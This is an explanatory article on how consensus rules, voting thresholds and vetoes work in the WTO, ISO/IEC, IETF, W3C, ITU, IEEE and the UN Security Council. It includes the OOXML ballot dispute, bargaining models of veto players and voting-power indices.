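# Consensus rules and veto power in international standards and evaluation bodies

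## What is a consensus rule, and when does it give a member a veto?

Under a consensus rule, a body adopts a proposal without a vote if no member, or no important group of members, maintains an objection to it. Many international organisations work this way. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of trade among 166 members, normally decides by consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), seek consensus on the text of their standards, which cover subjects from screw threads to artificial intelligence.

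A member has a veto if it can stop a decision that the others want. It blocks the decision when it uses that power, by voting no or maintaining an objection. A consensus rule does not always give members a veto, since an ISO committee can find that it has consensus while a member still objects. A veto can also exist under formal voting, as at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the United States can stop certain decisions alone. Whether a rule gives a member a veto depends on what counts as an objection and what the body may do after one is raised.

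### How many members it takes to stop a proposal

Under a simple majority rule, a proposal passes with more than half of the votes cast, so its opponents need half of them to defeat it. A qualified majority rule requires a larger share, commonly two-thirds or three-fourths, which reduces the size of the blocking minority, the smallest group whose no votes defeat a proposal. Under weighted voting, some members have more votes than others, usually because they pay more or have larger populations, so the size of a blocking minority depends on which members are in it. Under unanimity, every member must vote yes. A formal veto allows only the members named in a body's charter to stop a decision by voting no alone.

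One organisation may use several of these rules. For the WTO, four rows of the table below give the thresholds in its founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement, as set out in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026).

| Rule | Body and decision | What approval takes | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | WTO, ordinary decisions, if members resort to a vote | More than half of the votes cast | 83 votes, if everyone votes |
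| Qualified majority | WTO, binding interpretations of its agreements | Three-fourths of all members | 42 members |
| Weighted voting | IMF, amendments to its founding articles | Three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes | One: the United States, with a little over 16 per cent |
| Consensus, ISO/IEC test | ISO and IEC committees, drafts on their way to a national ballot | No sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned | No fixed number; the chair judges |
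| Consensus, WTO test | WTO, ordinary decisions | No formal objection from a member at the meeting | Any one member present |
| Unanimity | WTO, amendments to its rules on decision-making | Acceptance by every member | Any one member, present or not |
| Formal veto | UN Security Council, decisions on substance | Nine of 15 votes, and no vote against from a permanent member | Any one of the five permanent members |

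The WTO's 166 members have at most 165 votes, because the European Union and its 27 member states are all members but together may cast no more than 27 votes. The three-fourths threshold applies to the whole membership, so a member's absence has the same effect as a no vote.

### The ISO/IEC test and the WTO test

Flater (2024) points out in *Measuring social consensus* that many organisations call their procedures consensus-driven but have no agreed definition of consensus. The two definitions in the table lead to opposite results when a single member objects.

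ISO and IEC take their definition of consensus from a vocabulary called Guide 2. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces it. The definition is general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also seek to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity."

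Under the Directives, the joint procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), the committee's leadership, above all its chair, is solely responsible for deciding whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. An objection qualifies only if its supporters have voiced it at minuted meetings, an important part of the interests concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The leadership decides case by case which interests are concerned. If the objection doesn't qualify, the chair records it and continues with the draft. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed, since sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". Objectors who remain dissatisfied can appeal. The later national ballots have their own numerical thresholds.

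Under footnote 1 to Article IX of the Marrakesh Agreement, a WTO body has reached consensus unless a member attending the meeting "formally objects" to the proposal. The footnote does not require the objection to be important or shared by others, or the objector to give reasons. A single objection therefore prevents consensus in a WTO body, whereas the chair of an ISO committee may minute that one delegation out of thirty rejects a clause and move on.

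The ISO/IEC test has its own drawback, because it shifts power from the objector to whoever interprets the objection. Flater cites a case study of a Swedish committee working on ISO's information security standards, where most participants stayed silent and a small active group took it upon itself to decide when resistance was too strong. The study covers only one committee, but the wording of Guide 2 would not prevent the same thing elsewhere.

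A strict definition of consensus does not necessarily give each member a veto. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, requires that nobody in the group sustain an objection, so in theory one person can hold up a finding of consensus. Yet Nottingham (2024) explains in *Consensus in Internet Standards* that W3C chairs may record a decision over dissent once the group has duly considered the dissenters' concerns. He also warns that groups can still get stuck because participants come to treat any dissent as a failure. One member's objection is therefore a formal veto only if it is enough to prevent consensus and nobody has the authority to proceed without consensus.

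Consensus as the WTO defines it is still easier to reach than unanimity, because members need only refrain from objecting, and an absent member cannot object. Where the treaty requires acceptance by all, as it does for any amendment to Article IX itself, each of the 166 members must actively accept the change. A government that opposes the change, or never gets round to accepting it, can hold it up indefinitely.

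Australia has proposed bringing something like the ISO/IEC test into the WTO. According to Naidu, Australia's 2026 paper would keep the formal-objection test for fundamental decisions and apply a lower standard, no sustained opposition, to procedural and administrative ones. Members could try to make this change through a binding interpretation, which requires the support of three-fourths of them, but Naidu thinks it could be challenged as effectively an amendment. The alternative is a formal amendment, which every member must accept. Talks on decision-making continue, and Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) gives the ministerial conference due in 2028 as the target for some kind of outcome.

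### Where a veto comes from

A member's veto is clearest when a charter grants it. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each defeat a substantive Security Council resolution by voting against it. The ten other members have no such right. Amending the Charter requires ratification by all five, so none of them can lose its formal veto without its consent.

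A second kind of veto comes from withholding consensus, and here it matters whether the body could vote instead. The WTO could on most questions, because Article IX provides for a vote when members cannot reach consensus. Australia therefore argues that the veto is a matter of practice, not law. The practice is firm, however. An article on consensus by the trade policy scholar Wolfe and a former member of the WTO Secretariat has a section headed "Voting in the WTO? It will not happen".

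On some questions members have no vote to fall back on. Only consensus can add an agreement among part of the membership to the treaty's Annex 4, the list of WTO agreements that bind just the members that join them. Appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal for trade disputes, need consensus too. The United States has withheld it, and the tribunal has been unable to work since 2019, according to Swissinfo's *Will WTO member states be able to reform the organisation?*

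Finally, a member has a de facto veto if a decision would fail without its cooperation, whatever the voting rule. For example, under the ISO/IEC Directives, a proposal for a new standard needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members that vote. At least five of the members that approve it must also nominate experts for the work, or four in committees of 16 or fewer. If a committee has 20 participating members and only five have experts in the field, any one of those five can block the project by declining to nominate anyone, even if the other 19 vote in favour. To address this, the Directives allow a committee to ask the technical management board, which supervises the committees, to accept fewer nominations when few members have the necessary knowledge.

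### What happens if nothing is agreed

A veto lets a member block a proposal. What the member gets by using it depends on the default outcome, which applies if the body agrees on nothing, and on the member's outside option, which is what it can get by acting alone or in another forum.

Four flatmates share an internet contract and have agreed to change it only if nobody objects. Three want a faster, more expensive contract, while the fourth is content with the current one. If the current contract renews automatically, the default outcome is the slow connection at the old price, so the fourth flatmate loses nothing by objecting. If it expires at the end of the month, the default outcome is no internet for anyone, and a flatmate who objects loses the connection too. That loss matters less to a flatmate with unlimited phone data, which is an outside option the other three cannot take away.

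For most proposals in international bodies, the default outcome is the existing rule, so consensus inherently favours the status quo, as *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues. Flater goes further, saying that where consensus means unanimity, a defender of the status quo has a dictator's power. This slightly overstates the member's power, since a dictator can also impose something new, while a member with a veto can only keep the default outcome.

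Sometimes an arrangement lapses unless members agree to continue it. When a judge's term on the Appellate Body ended and members had not agreed on a successor, the seat stayed empty, so the United States could stop the tribunal's work without persuading anyone to abolish it. Other members then set up a separate arrangement for arbitrating appeals. Swissinfo reports that about 50 members, including the European Union and China, support it.

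### The arithmetic of many members

Each additional member with a veto makes an objection more likely. Suppose that each member accepts a given text with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* members accept it is then *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.99, this probability is 0.90 for a body of 10 members. It is 0.28 for the 128 members that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, had at the end of 1994, and 0.19 for the WTO's present 166.

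If all 166 members must accept a text, each has to accept it with a probability of about 0.996 for the text to have an even chance of passing. If that probability drops to 0.9, the chance that all 166 accept is about one in 40 million. A three-fourths majority, which takes 125 members, is still practically certain, because about 149 accept on average.

Real bodies reach consensus more often than this calculation predicts. The WTO could hardly function if four texts in five failed. One reason for the gap is that the calculation treats the text as fixed, while negotiators rewrite texts to remove objections. Nottingham describes such a case from the work on QUIC, a protocol for carrying internet traffic. Some network operators wanted the protocol to reveal information to the networks that carry it, and software implementers and privacy advocates resisted. After a series of proposals, the group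 settled on the "spin bit", a feature that implementers may leave out. This compromise raised *p* because both sides accepted the standard, although neither was enthusiastic.

Members also do not decide independently. They share interests and watch one another, and many coordinate. At the WTO, the African Group, the least developed countries and the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group all submit joint papers. If the 166 members fell into 20 blocs, and each bloc decided as one and accepted with probability 0.99, the chance of agreement would rise from 0.19 to 0.82. These blocs are hypothetical, but they show how much of the pessimism comes from assuming independence.

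Members also hold back from using their power to block. According to Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, when the WTO took over GATT's practice of consensus, members were expected to block only if a vital national interest was at stake. A government that mildly dislikes a text can therefore let it pass by staying silent, which counts as agreement under the footnote. This restraint is a custom, but some members now want to put it in writing. In Naidu's reading, the European Union's 2026 proposal for "responsible consensus" would allow members to set aside an objection, or require reasons for it, if the objector would have nothing to implement and no interest at stake. India, the African Group and the least developed countries defend the footnote as it stands.

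## How do standards organisations establish that they have consensus?

After the chair of an ISO or IEC committee decides that a draft has consensus, national standards bodies must still approve the text in ballots with fixed thresholds. In its guidance for those bodies, ISO calls this a "double level of consensus", because experts and market players agree on the draft and countries then agree in the vote. A country that fails to persuade the chair can still vote against the draft, but it needs other countries to do the same to block it.

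Each country has one vote. In each committee, it can be a participating member, which takes an active part and has to vote, or an observing member, which follows the work and may comment. Participating members make the committee's decisions, but every country can vote in the later ballots.

### From proposal to publication

The current ISO/IEC rules are in the 2026 edition of the Directives, which ISO (2026) scheduled to take effect on 5 October 2026. They require the following at each stage.

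| Stage | Who decides | What the draft needs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members | Two-thirds of the votes, and experts from at least four or five of the members in favour | 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Working group of experts | Consensus on a working draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | The chair | Consensus among the participating members | Eight to 16 weeks of comment on each draft |
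| Enquiry | All national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies | The same as at enquiry | Six weeks |

Older descriptions give different figures. For example, an ISO summary of the stages lists a simple majority for proposals and two months for the final ballot.

The proposal ballot is the place to argue that a standard should not exist. The secretariat counts a no vote only if the member gives a reason, but it may not judge whether the reason is a good one. ISO's guidance asks national bodies not to hinder a project once members have approved it.

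Experts in the working group act independently of their governments and national bodies, so countries make their first formal comments on the committee draft. The committee must respond to every comment. If two participating members object to the secretariat's plan to go straight to a new draft or to the enquiry ballot, the committee must discuss the text at a meeting. Two members can delay a draft this way, but they cannot keep it in committee against the chair's judgement. If the chair is in doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle the matter.

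The chair's judgement no longer counts in the ballots. The Directives state that sustained opposition does not apply there. National bodies vote yes, no or abstain, and they may not make a yes conditional on changes. A national body that will accept the text only with amendments must therefore vote no and give technical reasons. The count excludes abstentions and no votes submitted without technical comments.

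The number of countries needed to defeat a draft depends on who votes. Let *P* be the number of participating members that vote yes or no, and *O* the number of other national bodies that do. A draft fails if more than *P*/3 participating members vote no, or if more than (*P* + *O*)/4 national bodies in total vote no. If 30 participating members and 20 others vote, either 11 participating members or any 13 countries can defeat the draft. If only the 30 participating members vote, eight can defeat it, because the one-quarter limit is then stricter. Abstentions also lower the number of no votes needed. One country cannot block a draft alone under any realistic turnout.

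If a draft fails the enquiry ballot, the chair may put a revised version to an eight-week vote, return it to the committee for comment, or turn it into a Technical Specification, a lesser type of document for subjects still under development. A Technical Specification needs the votes of two-thirds of the participating members, and the one-quarter limit does not apply. Opponents who relied on votes from outside the committee could therefore defeat the full standard and still see much of its content published.

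Delay can also end a project. ISO and IEC automatically cancel any project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. The Directives set no maximum number of committee drafts, so objectors who keep persuading the chair that the text needs another draft may delay a project until it is cancelled, without winning a vote. The chair's power to record an objection and move on is the main protection against this.

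### Office Open XML

The best-known test of these thresholds concerned Office Open XML (OOXML), a file format for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Microsoft developed OOXML and submitted it to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as its own standard. In December 2006 Ecma submitted it to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, using the fast-track procedure. This procedure let an existing industry standard skip the drafting stages and go to national bodies as a finished draft. ISO already had a standard for a rival format, the Open Document Format, and ISO approval of OOXML was likely to help Microsoft win public contracts, as Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008) explained.

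OOXML failed both parts of the test when the ballot closed on 2 September 2007. According to the ISO press release in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007), 53 per cent of the votes from JTC 1's participating members were in favour, short of the required two-thirds. Of all national votes, 26 per cent were against, one percentage point above the limit. JTC 1 had 41 participating members, so six switching from no to yes would have been enough to reach two-thirds.

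The fast-track rules gave Ecma a second chance without a new ballot. National bodies had sent 3,500 comments with their votes, and the organisers removed duplicates to leave just over 1,000 separate issues. Delegates met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008 to deal with them. Discussing every issue in five eight-hour days would have left less than two and a half minutes for each. Delegates discussed the issues that national bodies had given priority, including accessibility and date formats, and decided the rest by vote. National bodies then had 30 days to change their original votes.

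By the time this period ended on 29 March, the result had reversed. ISO (2008) reported that 75 per cent of participating members' votes were now in favour and 14 per cent of all votes were against, so OOXML passed both parts of the test. ISO said the revisions had led enough countries to withdraw their no votes or change them to yes, but the totals cannot confirm this because they do not include countries' reasons. A substantial minority still opposed the draft, and the rules allowed the others to approve it anyway.

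### The appeals

The standards bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, complaining about the process. Mackie (2008), in *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals*, reported questions about whether members had enough time to study the final revisions before voting, or had seen them at all.

ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported that the heads of ISO and IEC recommended that the boards dismiss the appeals. Groklaw (2008), a website that covered legal disputes over software, published the voting paper sent to ISO's technical management board. The board's members could choose to drop each appeal or process it, which would have required a conciliation panel. They had until 4 August to reply.

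According to ISO's announcement, reproduced in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008), an appeal needed the support of two-thirds of the members of the ISO and IEC technical boards to go further. None of the four appeals reached that threshold. A little over a third of a board's members could end an appeal, even if a majority wanted to hear it. The boards approved publication on 15 August 2008, four and a half months after the vote on OOXML. The appeals had delayed the standard, which came out that November.

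The dispute also damaged ISO's standing among the objectors. Six members, including South Africa, questioned its relevance after the dismissal, according to Mail & Guardian. Government representatives from Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba and Paraguay then declared that they would no longer treat ISO standards as automatically valid for government use. ISO standards are voluntary, so a country that loses the vote can still refuse to use the standard.

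Under current rules, a national body has eight weeks to appeal against a decision. An appeal can go from a subcommittee to its parent committee, then to the technical management board and then to the organisation's council board, whose decision is final. An appeal can delay publication, but work on the draft continues in the meantime, up to and including the approval ballot.

The 2026 Directives also replace the fast track, the route by which OOXML was approved, with what ISO calls an adoption process. An outside document still goes to national bodies for an enquiry ballot, but if it fails that ballot, the adoption fails too. Work can then continue only through the ordinary stages, and only if the submitter chose that option at the start. Under these rules, OOXML could not have turned its defeat of September 2007 into approval through changed votes alone.

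### Rough consensus and the DISCUSS position

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols, cannot settle disputes by ballot because it has no formal membership and so, as Nottingham points out, nobody could determine who was entitled to vote. Its working groups look for rough consensus instead, which means they must answer objections, but objectors do not have to withdraw them.

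RFC 2418, the IETF document that sets the rules for working groups, leaves the chair to decide whether a group has reached rough consensus. The chair may ask for a show of hands or ask people to hum for the option they prefer, which gives an impression of support without a count. Under the RFC, 51 per cent of the group is less than rough consensus and 99 per cent is more, but there is no set threshold in between. A view also may not prevail because its supporters are loud or persistent.

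RFC 7282, Pete Resnick's explanation of the practice, shows why a percentage of support cannot establish rough consensus. The chair has to explain to objectors why the group will not accommodate their concern. If five people have found a technical flaw that a hundred supporters have not addressed, the group does not have rough consensus. Once the group has considered the flaw and has a good reason to accept it, the five can no longer hold up the draft, although they can appeal against the chair's finding. The chair can therefore use humming to find out whether objections exist, but still has to examine them.

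This method depends on people taking part in good faith and on the chair reading the group correctly. Nottingham warns that a chair can mistake a lack of interest for agreement. He also describes "consensus by exhaustion", in which the most persistent participants get their way because everyone else is tired of arguing. While standardising HTTP/2, a version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, participants went back and forth on a few issues without enough information to decide, so they reached consensus on accepting the result of a coin flip.

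An individual has more power at the next stage, when the Internet Engineering Steering Group reviews a working group's document before it can become a standard. Each area director on the steering group oversees a field such as routing or security, and any of them can enter a position called DISCUSS, which holds the document until that director clears it. The director must explain the problem, and the steering group's criteria rule out objections that concern only style or a preference for a different solution. The document's writers usually respond by changing the text or persuading the director that no change is necessary.

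A DISCUSS has no fixed expiry date, so under the ordinary procedure one area director can hold a document indefinitely. The other directors can overrule their colleague by switching to an alternative ballot, in which a single opponent cannot defeat the document. If they are unwilling to, the DISCUSS works as a veto. A participant who disagrees with the steering group's decision can appeal to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee that oversees the IETF's process.

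### The W3C, the ITU and the IEEE

Chairs at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) can record a decision despite dissent, but a dissatisfied participant can register a Formal Objection. W3C staff first try to find a solution that the objector accepts. If they fail, the W3C forms a Council from its Advisory Board, its Technical Architecture Group and its chief executive. The Council sustains or overrules the objection, by majority vote if its members cannot agree. One participant can therefore delay a specification during this process, but needs the Council's support to stop it. The procedure is "somewhat onerous", according to Nottingham, so a group has some reason to avoid it by compromising with an objector.

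The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) gives more weight to governments. It is a United Nations agency whose members are states, although companies take part in its standards work as sector members. Its study groups can approve a standard, which the ITU calls a Recommendation, through one of two procedures.

The ITU uses its traditional approval process for drafts with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on telephone numbering and tariffs. It first consults its member states, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree that the study group may consider the draft for approval. The decision at the meeting must then be unopposed, so a single state in the room can block the draft until that state drops its objection or the group finds wording it can accept. The study group can also refer the matter to the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which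 normally meets every four years.

Most technical drafts go through the alternative approval process, which is quicker and makes blocking harder. States and sector members have four weeks to comment on the draft, and if nobody makes a substantive comment, the Recommendation is approved without another meeting. If comments remain unresolved after further review, the study group can decide at its next meeting whether to approve the draft. Companies can argue against it there, but approval fails only if at least two of the states present oppose it.

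The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association whose standards include those behind Wi-Fi, relies more openly on voting. After a working group has prepared a draft, interested people or organisations join a balloting group. At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75 per cent of the yes and no votes must be in favour. A committee responds to the comments submitted with the votes. If some no voters remain unsatisfied, the IEEE sends their comments to the whole group so that other voters can reconsider. Objectors can block the draft if they persuade enough voters to bring the no votes above a quarter of the yes and no votes. Otherwise, they can only delay it until this exchange ends, when the IEEE's Standards Board can approve it despite their objections.

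### Consensus with a vote behind it

Standards organisations have legal reasons to describe their work as consensus. Nottingham cites a US government circular that encourages agencies to buy products based on consensus standards, and an EU regulation and WTO recommendations with similar aims. The American and European texts, like Guide 2, do not require unanimity, so an organisation can overrule an objector and still meet them.

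Most of these organisations look for a text that everyone can accept, but can also hold a vote that a single member cannot defeat. ISO and IEC hold that vote on every full standard, whereas the W3C and the IETF's steering group vote only when they cannot resolve an objection. The ITU's traditional process is the clearest exception, because one state can block approval at the meeting even if every other state present supports the draft.

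## What does a right to block buy in a negotiation?

A member that blocks a proposal gets only the default outcome. The right to block is usually worth more than that, because members who want a change need a proposal that the veto holder likes at least as much as the default. How much they must concede depends mainly on how bad the default is for the veto holder and on who writes the text.

### One proposer and one veto holder

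The standard way to analyse a right to block comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), a theoretical paper on how voters approve local budgets in the United States. In their agenda-setter model, an official proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, a fallback budget set by law applies. The official wants to spend as much as possible, knows what the voters want and faces no rival proposals. The official therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback, and voters cannot hold out for the one they like best.

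The same reasoning applies to a single member with a veto. Suppose a body is deciding how strict to make a rule, on a scale from 0 to 10. The existing rule is at 0, the proposer wants 10 and the veto holder wants 2. Each side's loss is the distance between the result and what it wants.

The veto holder's loss is 2 under the existing rule and would also be 2 if the rule were 4, so it accepts anything up to 4 (assuming it accepts when indifferent). The proposer offers 4 and the veto holder agrees. The minutes would show no block, but without the veto the proposer would have obtained 10.

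The veto holder wanted 2, however, and 4 leaves it no better off than the existing rule. The whole gain from agreement goes to the proposer, whose loss falls from 10 to 6. If the veto holder wrote the text, it would offer 2, and the other side would accept because 2 is still better for it than 0. Writing the text is therefore worth two units to either side. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, finds an early version of this point in Livy's account of how Rome's tribunes of the common people lost respect because they could only veto while their opponents governed.

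Blocking may also lead other governments to retaliate or become less helpful on another issue. If their reaction adds one unit to the veto holder's loss from blocking, the total loss is 3, so the veto holder accepts anything up to 5. In general, if the default outcome is *s*, the veto holder wants a higher value *v*, and the reaction adds *c* to its loss, the most it will accept is 2*v* − *s* + *c*. The table applies this formula to the example.

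| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Blocking costs the veto holder one unit | 5 |
| Blocking costs the veto holder six units | 10 |
| The existing rule is 1 instead of 0 | 3 |
| The existing rule is 2 | 2, since the veto holder rejects any increase |
| The veto holder writes the text | 2 |

If blocking costs six units, the veto is worth nothing, although the voting rule is the same as before.

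In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a lower default budget can have the seemingly perverse effect of raising spending. Their example is Oregon, where school boards could raise a certain amount without asking the voters, based on what the district had spent in 1916 plus 6 per cent a year. In some districts this amount was zero, so voters who rejected a budget risked leaving schools with no money. Romer and Rosenthal therefore predicted that these districts would spend more than otherwise similar ones with a generous default. They suggested this comparison as a test of the model but had not yet carried it out. They also warned that making government programmes lapse unless legislators renew them, a reform meant to control spending, could help agencies obtain larger budgets.

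How much an expiry date helps the proposer depends on how much the veto holder would lose if the arrangement lapsed. The United States was willing to let seats on the WTO's Appellate Body go empty, so the approaching end of each judge's term gave other members little leverage over it.

The model also assumes that the proposer makes one offer, which the other side can only accept or reject. ISO's ballots come close to this because they do not allow a conditional yes, but members can suggest their own wording earlier in the process. If the veto holder in the example could make counter-offers, the result would probably be between 2 and 4.

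### Which threats are credible

The veto holder could try to do better by announcing that it will block anything above 2. If the proposer offers 3 anyway, blocking would leave the veto holder with a loss of 2 instead of 1. A proposer who knows this can ignore the announcement. A threat to block is credible only if the veto holder would be better off blocking than accepting, which here means offers above 4.

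A member can make a stronger threat credible by arranging to lose something if it gives in. Suppose the veto holder is a government that has promised its parliament not to accept more than 2, and that breaking the promise would do it political damage equal to two units. Accepting 3 would now mean a combined loss of three units, one more than blocking, so the proposer has to offer 2.

This tactic is risky, because the proposer may have made promises too. If it has told its parliament that it will not settle for less than 3, and breaking that promise would be damaging enough, the existing rule stays in place. Without the promises, both governments would have preferred 3 to the existing rule.

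An outside option strengthens a veto holder's threat to block, even if the veto holder has made no promise. If it could get a result of 1 in another forum, it would accept no more than 3 in this one. The proposer may also have an outside option. If it could get the equivalent of 6 by working only with willing countries, it would have no reason to offer the veto holder 4.

### Why a proposer may ask for too much

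When both sides know what the veto holder will accept, nobody has to block anything. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) makes the agenda setter's problem more realistic by adding uncertainty about voter turnout. In an international negotiation, the proposer is more likely to be unsure what another government would accept.

Suppose that blocking is free again, and that there is a probability of 0.6 that the veto holder is flexible, meaning that it wants 4 and accepts anything up to 8. Otherwise it is strict, wants 2 and accepts up to 4. The proposer has two sensible offers:

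- If it offers 4, both types accept, and its loss is 6.
- If it offers 8, its loss is 2 when the veto holder is flexible and 10 when it is strict. The expected loss is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2.

The proposer therefore offers 8, and the veto holder blocks 40 per cent of the time. An offer between 4 and 8 would be worse for the proposer, because the strict type would still block it and the flexible type would have accepted 8.

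In this version of the model, a block is a sign that the proposer misjudged the veto holder. The proposer's gamble was reasonable, but both would have been better off with a rule of 3 than with 0.

The number of blocks is a poor measure of how much a veto is worth. If *p* is the probability that the veto holder is flexible, the proposer's expected loss is 10 − 8*p* from offering 8 and 6 from offering 4, so it offers 8 only when *p* is above 0.5. When *p* is 0.51, the proposer offers 8 and the veto holder blocks 49 per cent of the time. When *p* is 0.49, the proposer offers 4 and the veto holder never blocks. A strict veto holder loses 2 whether it blocks an offer of 8 or accepts an offer of 4.

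### Blocking for reputation or for an audience

After a block, the proposer could conclude that the veto holder is strict and return with an offer of 4. This gives a flexible veto holder a reason to block too. Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) studies this kind of behaviour in US presidents, who can veto bills passed by Congress. One of his models is about reputation building, which he describes as "the deliberate manipulation of beliefs through vetoes."

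Suppose the same two members will negotiate twice, starting from an existing rule of 0 each time, and the proposer first offers 8. A flexible veto holder that prefers a rule of 4 has a loss of 4 whether it accepts or blocks. If it accepts, the proposer learns that it is flexible and offers 8 again. If it blocks and the proposer takes it to be strict, the proposer next offers 4. Blocking therefore leaves the flexible veto holder no worse off in the first negotiation and reduces its loss in the second from 4 to 0.

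A proposer who anticipates this will be less sure what a block means, since both types have reason to block, and may make a better first offer instead. *Presidential Reputation and the Veto* (McCarty, 1997) uses a similar model to show that the implicit threat of reputation building can make a legislature more accommodating before the president has vetoed anything. The model can also produce a "honeymoon period" after which the president's influence declines, because a reputation is worth less when fewer negotiations remain. International organisations have no fixed last meeting, so a government may have reason to protect its reputation for longer than a president does.

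The US Congress made concessions in 80 per cent of the bills that it passed again after a presidential veto, according to *Cameron*, a book summary on adambrown.info. This is consistent with presidents vetoing the first versions to build a reputation, but also with Congress misjudging what the president would sign and then correcting its mistake.

A member may also block because others are watching. Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, analyse a president and a Congress that both want to impress voters, and they point out that national leaders in international negotiations also have to satisfy domestic politicians and voters. In the original example, suppose voters at home reward the veto holder for blocking. If the reward is worth one unit, the veto holder accepts nothing above 3, so the proposer has to offer 3. If it is worth more than two units, the veto holder blocks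 every offer, even one of 2.

The proposer may have an audience too. It could offer 10, knowing that the veto holder will refuse, and then blame the veto holder for the failure. The proposer would give up the chance to reduce its loss from 10 to 6, so it must value the blame at more than four units. The proposer wants this kind of block, so no misjudgement is involved.

### When several members have a veto

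Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary for a change. Each veto player rejects proposals that it likes less than the existing rule. The proposals they would all accept form the winset, and when the winset is small, large changes are impossible. Adding veto players, or increasing the distance between their preferences, can make the winset smaller.

In the original example, the proposer and the veto holder can agree on any increase up to 4. If another member also has a veto and wants 1, it accepts nothing above 2, so the proposer has to offer 2. If this other member instead wanted −1, a looser rule than the existing one, it would reject every increase and the proposer would reject every reduction, so the rule would stay at 0.

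Some additional veto players do not change the outcome. A member that wants 3 accepts anything up to 6, so it would not object to the 4 that the original veto holder already demands. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, adding a veto player whose position lies among those of the others does not change the possible results. If the body gave a veto to 100 more members that want something between 2 and 10, the proposer would still offer 4.

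The number of members with a veto can therefore be misleading. On a single question like the one in the example, the outcome depends on the position of the member most reluctant to change the existing rule. A large body whose members mostly agree may decide more easily than three governments whose positions are far apart. The earlier WTO calculation did not account for this because it treated every extra member as a new risk.

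A smaller winset also reduces the advantage of drafting the proposal. In the original example, the drafter can choose an outcome between 2 and 4. Once a member that wants −1 also has a veto, it no longer matters who drafts the proposal.

Tsebelis excludes from his theory bargains in which a veto player accepts a bad result on one issue in return for a promise on another, because they could make almost any outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. Governments that negotiate several issues at once can make such bargains, so his theory predicts outcomes more clearly for a single proposal than for a large package.

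His evidence comes mostly from national politics. He found that parliamentary democracies with few veto players passed significant laws on working time and working conditions more often than those with many, especially when the many were far apart. Countries with many veto players passed more laws overall, but fewer important ones.

König and Finke (2007) apply the theory to reform of the European Union's treaties, which every member government had to accept. After ten countries joined in 2004, the 25 governments agreed on a modest text that kept as many provisions of the existing treaty as it changed. French and Dutch voters then rejected it. Tsebelis holds that a referendum adds a veto player, so the text had to satisfy these voters as well as the governments. The governments' agreement shows that 25 vetoes do not prevent all change, although they may limit its extent.

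### Measuring the power that a voting rule gives

Shapley and Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) contains the best-known attempt to quantify voting power. In their model, members vote yes one at a time in random order, and the member whose vote first makes the proposal pass is pivotal. A member's score on the Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal, so all members' scores add up to 1.

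A substantive UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. An elected member is pivotal only if it votes ninth, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected members.

The probability of voting ninth out of 15 is 1/15. There are 3,003 ways to choose which eight of the other 14 members vote earlier. In 84 of these, the eight consist of the five permanent members and three elected ones. The score of an elected member is therefore:

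1/15 × 84/3,003 ≈ 0.0019

The ten elected members together score about 0.0186. The permanent members share the rest equally, so each of them scores:

(1 − 0.0186) / 5 ≈ 0.196

By this measure, a permanent member has about 105 times as much voting power as an elected one. The index is also useful for comparing the rules before and after 1965, when the UN increased the number of elected members from six to ten and the required votes from seven to nine. According to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, the permanent members' combined score fell only from 98.7 to 98.14 per cent. The elected members gained slightly as a group, but each had less power than before because more members shared the group's total.

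The calculation treats every vote as yes or no. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without defeating a resolution, so it can let a text pass without supporting it.

Under unanimity, the index is much less informative. The last member to vote is always pivotal, and each of the *n* members is equally likely to be last, so every member scores 1/*n*. If all 166 WTO members must accept a rule, each scores about 0.006. Members with one vote each would have the same score under a simple majority, even though none could block a decision alone, because the index measures only each member's share of a fixed total of voting power.

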